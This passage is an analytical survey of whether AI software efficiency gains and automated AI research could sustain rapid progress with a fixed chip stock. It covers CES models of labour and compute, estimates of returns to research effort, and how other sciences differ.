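The largest published figures, such as Epoch AI's 13-fold a year, measure falling prices, so they include more than better software. Another study, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that prices fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Companies have also spent more on training models to make them cheaper to run, and nobody has separated this effect from that of better methods.

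The measured rate of progress also depends on the level of ability. In *The Price of Progress*, the price of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The first model to reach a new level is usually expensive, and cheaper ones follow quickly. A study of recently achieved abilities will therefore find faster progress than a study of older ones.

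The lowest figure in the table leaves out every gain that grows with the size of the training run, and those gains were the largest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If this trend continues up to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical training run for a notable model in 2023 but far below the largest, the switch to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data cut it by another factor of 3.7.

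Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the improvements they studied produced a combined 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. By their estimate, these two changes account for 88% of that gain, measured in log points. The improvements that work equally well at every scale contributed only a factor of 2.6. For a small training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain over the same period may be only about 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips.

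Even whether training efficiency seems to improve can depend on the model used for comparison. Suppose a company trains a larger sparse Transformer every year and changes nothing else. Its efficiency seems to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with size. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer, however, stays at a factor of two.

These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, while large models today have up to a trillion. Researchers have also spent much more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

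### What would happen if the chip stock stopped growing

If yearly deliveries of AI chips keep growing 2.5-fold, the world's stock of AI compute will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026, or 0.99 log points. Software efficiency is growing 0.92 log points a year, so effective compute would grow 1.91 log points, or almost sevenfold. If the chip stock stopped growing and software kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 48% as fast, measured in log points.

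At this rate, software alone would multiply effective compute (the work the chips could do) by 100 in five years. If the chip stock also grew 2.7-fold a year, the same increase would take 2.4 years, so freezing the chip stock would roughly double the time needed to reach any given level. But after five years, effective compute would be about 14,000 times its starting level with a growing chip stock, 140 times as much as with a frozen one.

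| Growth in software efficiency | Basis | Share of growth that remains without new chips | Gain from software in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold a year | gains equal at every scale | 8% | 1.6-fold |
| 1.5-fold a year | low end of Tadepalli's range | 30% | 8-fold |
| 2.5-fold a year | Tadepalli's central estimate | 48% | 100-fold |
| 3.2-fold a year | *The Price of Progress* | 54% | 350-fold |
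| 7.5-fold a year | high end of Tadepalli's range | 67% | 24,000-fold |

Even the low end of Tadepalli's range would turn 20 million researcher-equivalents into about 160 million. But all these figures rest on the assumption that efficiency would keep improving as it did when compute and research staff were growing quickly.

One reason to doubt this is that companies have used growing training compute to make models cheaper to run. If they had used all of that growth, 4.5-fold a year, to train smaller models for longer, running costs would have fallen 2.1- to 4.5-fold a year without better methods. They used much of it to make models more capable instead, so it probably lowered running costs by less than that range. *The Price of Progress* corrects for cheaper hardware and competition but not for growth in training compute, so some of its 3.2-fold gain could disappear if that growth stopped.

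In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues raise the related objection that limits on compute could slow software progress substantially if most improvements depend on scale. But a company whose training runs stay at the size they assume for 2023 can still use every method that works well at that size, so the 88% share doesn't mean that 88% of progress would stop. They estimate that replacing 2012 methods with those of 2023 would improve the company's efficiency 3,360-fold without any new chips. The company would lose only the extra savings that existing methods bring as training runs get larger.

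So the 1.09-fold rate is too pessimistic for a company that already has a lot of compute. But the 3,360-fold gain came mostly from one design change, and companies can't count on finding another on schedule. They may also need large experiments to recognise one, because a method that helps only at large scale looks unpromising in a small test.

### More tokens for each task

Cheaper tokens don't always make the best AI cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the best available model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Newer models are often larger and generate many more tokens before they answer. If the price per token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many tokens, the bill rises tenfold.

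Among models with the best performance for their price, the yearly improvement in science test scores drops by almost half when the analysis holds cost constant, so about half of the measured progress went along with higher spending. Holding cost constant makes much less difference in mathematics and software engineering, perhaps because those abilities gained more from extra training.

Zhu looked for a fall in the price of a completed task and could not establish one, but his data are too weak to rule one out. The token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026, which he applied to all earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI's researchers used to find the 13-fold yearly fall, so Zhu says he cannot test that result with them.

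This objection concerns how a laboratory uses its chips more than how efficient its software is. If the cost of running the best model triples each year, a fixed budget pays for only a third as many copies of the newest model. But the laboratory can still run last year's model, and in more copies than before. It will choose the newer model when one better AI researcher is worth more than several weaker ones. Multiplying today's number of AI researchers by the gain in efficiency therefore gives too high a result unless their ability is held at today's level.

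### The rebound effect

When software makes AI cheaper, people use more of it, and total electricity use can rise even though each task needs less. Economists call this the rebound effect. Its size depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the cost falls by 1%. If efficiency improves by a factor *s* and the elasticity is *e*, then:

work done = s^e

compute and electricity used = s^(e − 1)

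The table shows what happens when efficiency doubles, assuming that users get the full saving and that chips and power are available at the same price.

| Elasticity of demand | Work done | Electricity used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |

When software doubles the work done per unit of electricity, electricity use rises only if the elasticity of demand is above 1, and the amount of work then more than doubles. The extra power goes to tasks that nobody would have paid for at the old cost, so growing electricity use doesn't show that efficiency gains have failed to increase research. If no more chips or power are available, electricity use stays the same and the work still doubles.

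Forecasts of demand differ on how strong the rebound will be. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the world will use 24 times as many tokens by 2030, which is 2.2-fold growth a year over four years. If the compute needed per token fell 2.5-fold a year, total compute use would fall slightly. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, compute use would grow fourfold a year even with the same efficiency gain. Both calculations leave out the move to larger models, which need more compute per token.

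A rebound in demand can still hurt research indirectly. If cheaper AI attracts many more customers, they compete with researchers for the same chips and push up the price of computing. A university that rents its chips might then afford fewer experiments. A company that owns its chips can avoid this by reserving a fixed share for research. Every gain in efficiency then lets its AI researchers do more work, however much customer demand grows.

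## Experiments as a limit on research

AI researchers can benefit from software improvements only if they can test their ideas. Someone who thinks a new training method will save compute usually has to train one model with it and another without it, then compare the two, and both models need chips. If there are too few chips for such tests, the shortage slows the software progress that was meant to make up for limited hardware.

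How much experiments limit research depends on how far reasoning can replace them. Good researchers choose better experiments, make them smaller and stop the hopeless ones early, but they still need to run some.

### A formula for labour and compute

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For AI research it looks like this:

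Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is the pace of software progress.
- K is the compute available for experiments.
- L is the amount of research labour, human or AI.
- α (alpha) is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1.
- ρ (rho) measures how easily labour and compute replace each other.

Y, K and L all equal 1 today, so Y = 10 means progress at ten times today's pace. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). At ρ = 1, labour and compute are perfect substitutes. When ρ is negative, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps the pace of progress.

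Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, works out this maximum for equal weights (α = 0.5). Suppose that compute stays at 1 and AI labour grows without limit. At ρ = −1, L^ρ is simply 1 ÷ L, which shrinks towards zero. It also shrinks towards zero at other negative values of ρ, though more slowly if ρ is close to zero. The labour term then disappears from the formula, which leaves:

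highest possible Y = 0.5^(1/ρ)

An unlimited number of perfect researchers could multiply the pace of progress by at most 2 at ρ = −1, 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 32 at ρ = −0.2.

The table also shows the effect of a 2,000-fold increase in labour. This is roughly the increase from the 10,000 people at the leading AI companies to the 20 million researcher-equivalents that OpenAI's chips might support.

| ρ | Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 2,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
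|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 12 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 16 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 22 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 45 | no limit |

At ρ = −0.5 or below, 2,000 times today's labour brings progress close to its maximum. At ρ = −0.2, reaching even half the maximum would take about 14,000 times today's labour.

The maximum, α^(1/ρ), depends just as much on the weights, and α can be estimated from spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company buys its inputs as cheaply as possible, the effect of each input on output matches its share of spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, α is 2/3, and the maximum falls from 32 to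 7.6 at ρ = −0.2 and from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4. Assuming equal weights may therefore overstate the maximum.

### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to measure this elasticity for AI research. They reasoned that when wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee. The size of that response gives the elasticity:

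ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. If wages double relative to compute prices and the company then uses four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Each observation is one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, although the years they list add up to 25.

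When compute is measured directly, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. At that value, adding AI labour could keep speeding up progress without limit, even on the same chips.

Their other model counts experiments instead of raw compute. Larger AI models may need larger tests, so Whitfill and Wu define the number of experiments near the size of the largest models as:

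E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

The factor x is the benefit of learning from smaller tests. If a test a thousandth the size of the largest training run is informative enough, x is 1,000. With E in place of compute, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

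The two results come from different interpretations of the same history. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which is consistent with substituting compute for labor. But the largest models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the cost of one full-size experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, as they would if they couldn't replace it with labor.

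Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and methods:

| Data or method | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted for other influences, using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

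They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But when they calculate compute prices differently, the raw-compute elasticity falls to 0.89, slightly below 1, the dividing line between complements and substitutes. The difference from 1 is too small to detect with these data.

Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for it, so they assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took the ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of frontier-size experiments changes only if x changes. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation in the experiments model, which helps explain why that model appears to account for 98% of the variation.

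Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which would make the ratio nine instead of a third. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimated elasticities would not change, but if the true ratio changed over time, both elasticities could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the experiments estimate could be "badly wrong".

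Other estimates are rough too. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using.

Still, the raw-compute model has a problem that better data might not fix. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not change its estimate, but it lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to about zero. This is some evidence that the size of the largest models matters. Whitfill and Wu don't say which model is right, and both later joined Cunningham's team, whose paper calls their findings inconclusive.

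The choice between the models greatly affects whether a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible. Whitfill and Wu find that, with an elasticity below 1, an explosion could happen only if each improvement made further improvements so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would make ever faster progress. They consider this fairly implausible.

### Epoch AI's argument and Davidson's replies

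Epoch AI argued in a blog post, which Davidson quotes, that limited compute could end a software-driven explosion early. If ideas and experiments are complements, progress accelerates only until experiments run short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how strongly they complement each other in AI research, so it looked at other parts of the economy. In 2014, Oberfield and Raval estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI thought a similar value in AI research would stop the acceleration before software became ten times as efficient.

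An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to ρ of about −0.4, which limits progress to about six times today's pace if the inputs are weighted equally. Davidson isn't sure how Epoch AI arrived at its tenfold figure and offers the sixfold limit as his reconstruction. The pace would also fall after peaking, because new ideas get harder to find and the company would have no additional compute to test them.

Davidson objects to using estimates from manufacturing for several reasons. The studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply labour by thousands. Many of the studies also measure changes within only a year or so. Over longer periods, firms reorganise their work and the elasticity tends to be closer to 1. Fast AI systems doing research might reorganise theirs within weeks. Finally, the estimates cover additional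 workers but not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times.

These are good reasons to set aside the figure of 0.7, but they don't establish that the true elasticity is higher. It could be lower, because an AI company, unlike a washing machine factory, might need larger tests for every new model.

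Davidson's own estimate is that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He reached it by asking how much unlimited numbers of superb researchers could speed up progress with today's chips. He finds a speed-up of less than tenfold implausible and one of less than 30-fold doubtful, based on conversations with AI researchers about how much they could still optimise. This is an informed guess, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a lower maximum speed-up.

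#### Smaller experiments

Researchers may not need tests close to the size of the largest models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments. Davidson adds that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of full-size experiments the world could run has fallen for a decade. If progress depended on that number, it should have slowed.

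Figures in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast commissioned by Google DeepMind, support the first part of this argument. The computing power of installed AI chips grew about 2.3-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold. One such run used about 2.5% of the world's capacity, so about 40 could run at once, and that number was roughly halving every year. An elasticity near zero is hard to reconcile with steady software progress over this period, unless researchers also got better at learning from small tests. Davidson expects AI researchers to keep getting better at this.

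Small tests may still miss the most important improvements. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article for Epoch AI by a University of Chicago team, reviews past advances and finds that the largest took a lot of compute to develop and confirm. Davidson's reply therefore works for many routine improvements but is weaker for rare changes such as the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

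#### Better choice of experiments

There is some evidence that AI systems doing research could also use the same chips for more promising experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

But the gain from choosing better experiments is limited. If one experiment in ten currently leads to an improvement, perfect judgement would produce at most ten times as many improvements from the same number of experiments. After that, progress would again depend on compute. The CES formula already includes this gain, because choosing better experiments is one way labour replaces compute. It is a reason to expect ρ to be closer to zero, and adding it separately would count it twice.

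#### Cheaper experiments

Davidson's most important reply is that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. A company that doubles its training efficiency can run twice as many tests on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then both increase. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress whatever the value of ρ, so the pace no longer has a fixed maximum.

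Chan and colleagues explain in a note that more efficient software may not ease the limit on experiments, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training in the same proportion. Suppose a company needs 10,000 chip-days to train its best model and has 30,000 chip-days for experiments, enough for three full-size tests. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the company can match its old model with 5,000 chip-days, so it can run six tests at that level. But if it uses the gain to train a better model with the same 10,000 chip-days, a full-size test of the new model still takes 10,000 chip-days, and the company can still run only three.

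The reply therefore holds for a company that wants to make AI of a given ability cheaper, for example to run more copies of a system that already matches human experts. It fails if the company wants ever more capable models and has to test ideas at each model's full size.

#### Improvements without large experiments

Some ways of improving AI need few large experiments. Developers can write better tools and instructions for an existing model, or collect better data from its use. Davidson argues that a lack of compute would stop progress only if it blocked every such approach, because researchers would switch to whichever one still worked. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much these approaches could improve AI without new training methods.

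#### How strong the limit is

Davidson concludes that compute probably won't stop an explosion in its early stages but could later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. He also says the choice between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 makes little difference early on. But with equal weights and 2,000 times the labour, the pace is 12 times today's at ρ = −0.2 and 45 times at ρ = 0, already almost a fourfold difference.

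Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, call the evidence mixed. They accept that the available data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They also say it is unclear whether experiments must grow that way, and that only more data can settle the question.

The way companies divide their chips gives some evidence about whether experiments limit research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. If more AI labour were useless without more experiments, OpenAI would have had little reason to shift compute towards it. But the increase may only show that AI had become good enough at coding to be worth running, and the share may still be small.

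An experiment inside an AI company would give a much better answer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and compute research teams get, then comparing their progress. Because this is expensive, companies could vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If managers expect doubling the staff to help only when compute doubles too, experiments are the bottleneck.

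### How other sciences differ

AI research is unusual because its experiments run on the same kind of hardware as AI researchers do. In other fields, extra chips may help AI researchers think but not help them run experiments.

| Field | How researchers test an idea | Likely limit once AI does most of the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | check a proof | compute to run AI, and people to check results |
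| AI research | train and compare models | compute for experiments |
| Weather prediction | compare forecasts with measurements | data from sensors |
| Materials science | make a sample and measure it | laboratories |
| Drug development | laboratory work, then trials on people | laboratories, trials and approval |

Mathematics needs almost no experiments. In the CES formula, the weight of experimental compute is therefore close to zero, and output can grow almost in proportion to AI labour. Software that halves the compute needed to run AI mathematicians can almost double the work they do on the same chips.

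In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so the manuscripts can't all be counted as established results yet. If an expert needed a week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take that person almost 14 years. Lean proofs reduce this work, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

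*AI in 2030* listed proving a substantial new theorem without help as a task on which AI had shown little progress. Epoch AI thought AI could plausibly do this before 2030. If some of the more ambitious manuscripts are correct, AI did it years before then.

Weather prediction is a middle case. Researchers can test a new method against decades of stored measurements, which takes only computing. But Epoch AI expects much further improvement to come from new sources of data, and collecting that data takes money, equipment and sometimes permission to install sensors.

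Biology depends much more on physical work. AI can predict the shape of a protein or suggest a molecule that might bind to it, but someone then has to make the molecule and test it in cells, animals and people. Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to rely more on feedback that is slow, noisy or expensive. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, two at a desk and eight in laboratories and trials. An AI that finished the desk work instantly would shorten the process by only a fifth. After that, neither more chips nor better software for the desk work would save more time.

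AI could still increase the number of new drugs by choosing better candidates. If twice as many of the drugs that enter trials worked, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments, although each trial would take just as long. As in AI research, better choices get more out of a fixed number of tests, but only until almost every test succeeds.

In materials science, too, a computer can propose thousands of new compounds in the time a laboratory takes to make one and measure its properties. Cunningham and colleagues think faster AI progress could bring breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, while messier fields advance slowly.

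Epoch AI expects that by 2030 "anything physical in scientific R&D will have advanced proportionally less than anything digital". It forecasts more software, more mathematical results and more early-stage biology. It also forecasts that AI assistants will raise productivity by at least 10–20% on work that involves no experiments. That figure comes from coding-assistant trials that began in late 2023, so it is probably too low for the AI systems of 2026.

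Under current rules, any drug that regulators approve by 2030 is already in development. Epoch AI notes that a growing stock of untested ideas would give companies and governments strong reasons to speed up physical research, but its forecast doesn't include the effects of such efforts. Companies could build more laboratories and automate them. Drug trials are harder to shorten because some effects take years to appear, however many computers are available.

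## Whether software progress can continue on fixed hardware

Software progress could keep slowing even at a company with enough chips for its experiments. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. But developers can make each improvement only once, and the remaining ones are harder to make. For example, they have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and data. Progress on fixed hardware speeds up if the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty, and otherwise slows down.

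The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues disagree that it is certain, because machines could take over all AI research and still make less progress each year if ideas become harder to find faster than the machines multiply.

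### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues describe the loop with the same standard model of research that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, written in a different form:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of the software, such as its efficiency.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is the amount of research effort.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly progress responds to effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1.
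- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, a fixed team's percentage growth rate halves each time the software doubles in quality.

Once AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. E is then proportional to A, so E = kA, where k depends on the number of chips. Putting kA in place of E and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

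growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ − β)

On fixed hardware, the growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually state this condition with the returns to research effort, r = λ ÷ β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

When r is below 1, chips and power set the pace in the long run. Suppose the chip stock grows steadily, so that k grows too. The growth rate of software then settles at:

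growth rate of software = r ÷ (1 − r) × growth rate of the chip stock

At r = 0.8, software efficiency eventually grows four times as fast as the chip stock, with both rates measured in log points. If the stock grows 1.7-fold a year, software efficiency grows about eightfold. If the stock grows only 10% a year, software efficiency grows about 1.5-fold, and if the stock stops growing, software progress slows towards zero. So software can account for most of the growth in effective compute even when the supply of chips determines how fast software improves.

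### Three cases

Suppose β is about 1 and software efficiency takes 4.5 months to double at first, the figure Chan and colleagues use. Each doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings.

| λ − β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First thousandfold gain | Next thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.39 | 76% | 18 months | 5 weeks |
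| 0 | 1 | 100% | 45 months | 45 months |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 115% | 91 months | 30 years |

Even when progress slows, the first thousandfold gain in software takes less than eight years. A chip stock growing 1.7-fold a year would increase about 55-fold in that time. Software on fixed hardware would improve faster than that chip stock grows for about six years, then more slowly. An r slightly below 1 would therefore leave a long period in which software matters more than new chips.

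The times in the table also depend on the starting speed. They assume a first doubling of 4.5 months, which corresponds to the fastest of the measured rates of software progress. At the central estimate of 2.5-fold a year, the first doubling takes about nine months, and every time in the table is twice as long.

In the accelerating case, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 19 months. That can't happen, because software will approach its own limit first. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then.

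### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past growth. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the equation requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of software. It follows that:

r = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compared software progress with the growth of research inputs in this way. Tadepalli sets its result beside three other studies: *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024).

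| Study | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval for a third area of AI runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

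The estimates of r use a rough measure of research effort, the number of different people who had published papers in each field. Chan and colleagues point out that this leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. If those fields grew faster than the one counted, total effort grew faster than the estimate assumes and the true r is lower, but if they grew more slowly, the true r is higher.

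### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine:

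4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation starts from today's pace of progress. If millions of AI researchers suddenly replaced a few thousand people, progress might speed up immediately, before any AI-made software improvements had produced better AI researchers. But today's pace depends partly on growing compute, which the calculation holds fixed.

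The λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high, since economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, as Tadepalli does in his model. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, so researchers would have to help one another more than they duplicate work. A lower λ slows the acceleration even if r stays the same. With the λ of 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, and an r of 1.39, progress would become ten times faster after 30 months instead of 17.

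Chan and colleagues give several more reasons to doubt the estimates of r, some of which could mean that r is higher. Most studies measure only the training of the basic model. They leave out later training and the tools that let an AI system act as an agent, both of which have improved a great deal. A more capable system may also be worth more than extra copies of a weaker one.

Other problems could slow the loop whatever the value of r. Developers are on track to run short of new internet text after 2028, even at the current rate of progress. The shortage may affect AI research less than other fields, because an AI system can try a change, measure the result and learn from it. Some research tasks may also remain hard to automate, and nobody has good data on which ones.

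### Past gains came while compute was growing

The most serious doubt is whether the historical estimates of r apply to fixed hardware. Compute and the number of researchers grew together, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have been possible only because they had more chips. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower if compute were fixed or growing slowly.

Estimates of r that count only researchers could be far too high for predicting progress on fixed hardware. Suppose research output depends one-third on labour and two-thirds on experimental compute, in line with the spending shares for AI training, and both inputs grew at the same rate. If a study that counts only researchers estimates r at 1.39, labour accounts for only a third of that, so r with fixed compute would be about 0.46 and progress would fade quickly. Progress would accelerate on fixed chips only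 if the study's estimate were above 3.

The example assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that compute falls as fast as software improves, both research inputs grow without new chips and r stays at 1.39. Whether the true value of r is above or below 1 could therefore depend on whether experiments must grow with the largest models, which is disputed.

Some software improvements also need large training runs to work well. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what this could mean:

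AI capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. So a large number of AI researchers could invent much better methods that their company lacked the chips to use.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation for the same history. Researchers expected compute to keep growing, so they had more reason to look for methods that work at large scale than for other methods. If the chip stock stopped growing, they might look for different improvements and find them. We can't tell from the historical data which explanation is right, because AI companies have never had to work with a fixed amount of compute for long.

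### Tadepalli's two conditions

The growth equation has a single measure of software quality, but AI can improve by doing its current tasks with less compute or by learning to do new ones. Tadepalli's model separates these improvements. It treats research as many tasks that are all needed to some extent. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can perform, and capability is the share of tasks it can perform.

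An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything else back. In the model, the most research that a fixed number of people could achieve with unlimited AI labour is:

human research alone × (share of tasks only humans can do)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets to 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research at most sixfold. If it can do 90%, the maximum is about 370-fold, because people can concentrate on the remaining tenth.

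If capability is the only thing that improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. People can then concentrate on fewer tasks, but the number of AI researchers stays the same, so progress eventually slows as ideas get harder to find.

#### Efficiency returns

Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each type of improvement, and both returns must be above 1. He calculates the return for efficiency by dividing the annual growth in software efficiency (0.92 log points) by the annual growth in AI companies' staff (0.86 log points, or about 2.4-fold). The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

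This is so close to 1 that the answer depends on which data he uses. The return would be 1.36 if he had used only the 3.2-fold yearly gain estimated from the price of science tests, and 0.86 if he had used the 2.1-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found for training.

#### Capability returns

No complete list of AI research tasks exists, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

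These figures give capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate assumes that METR's tasks have the same mix of short and long work as real AI research, and that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. But choosing a research direction may take an expert an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a month of programming.

#### What the simulations show

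To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the growth rates and other inputs.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% is the share of simulations that meet both conditions when he draws the inputs from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Different ranges would give a different share, and he says the figure is not the probability of an explosion.

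His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

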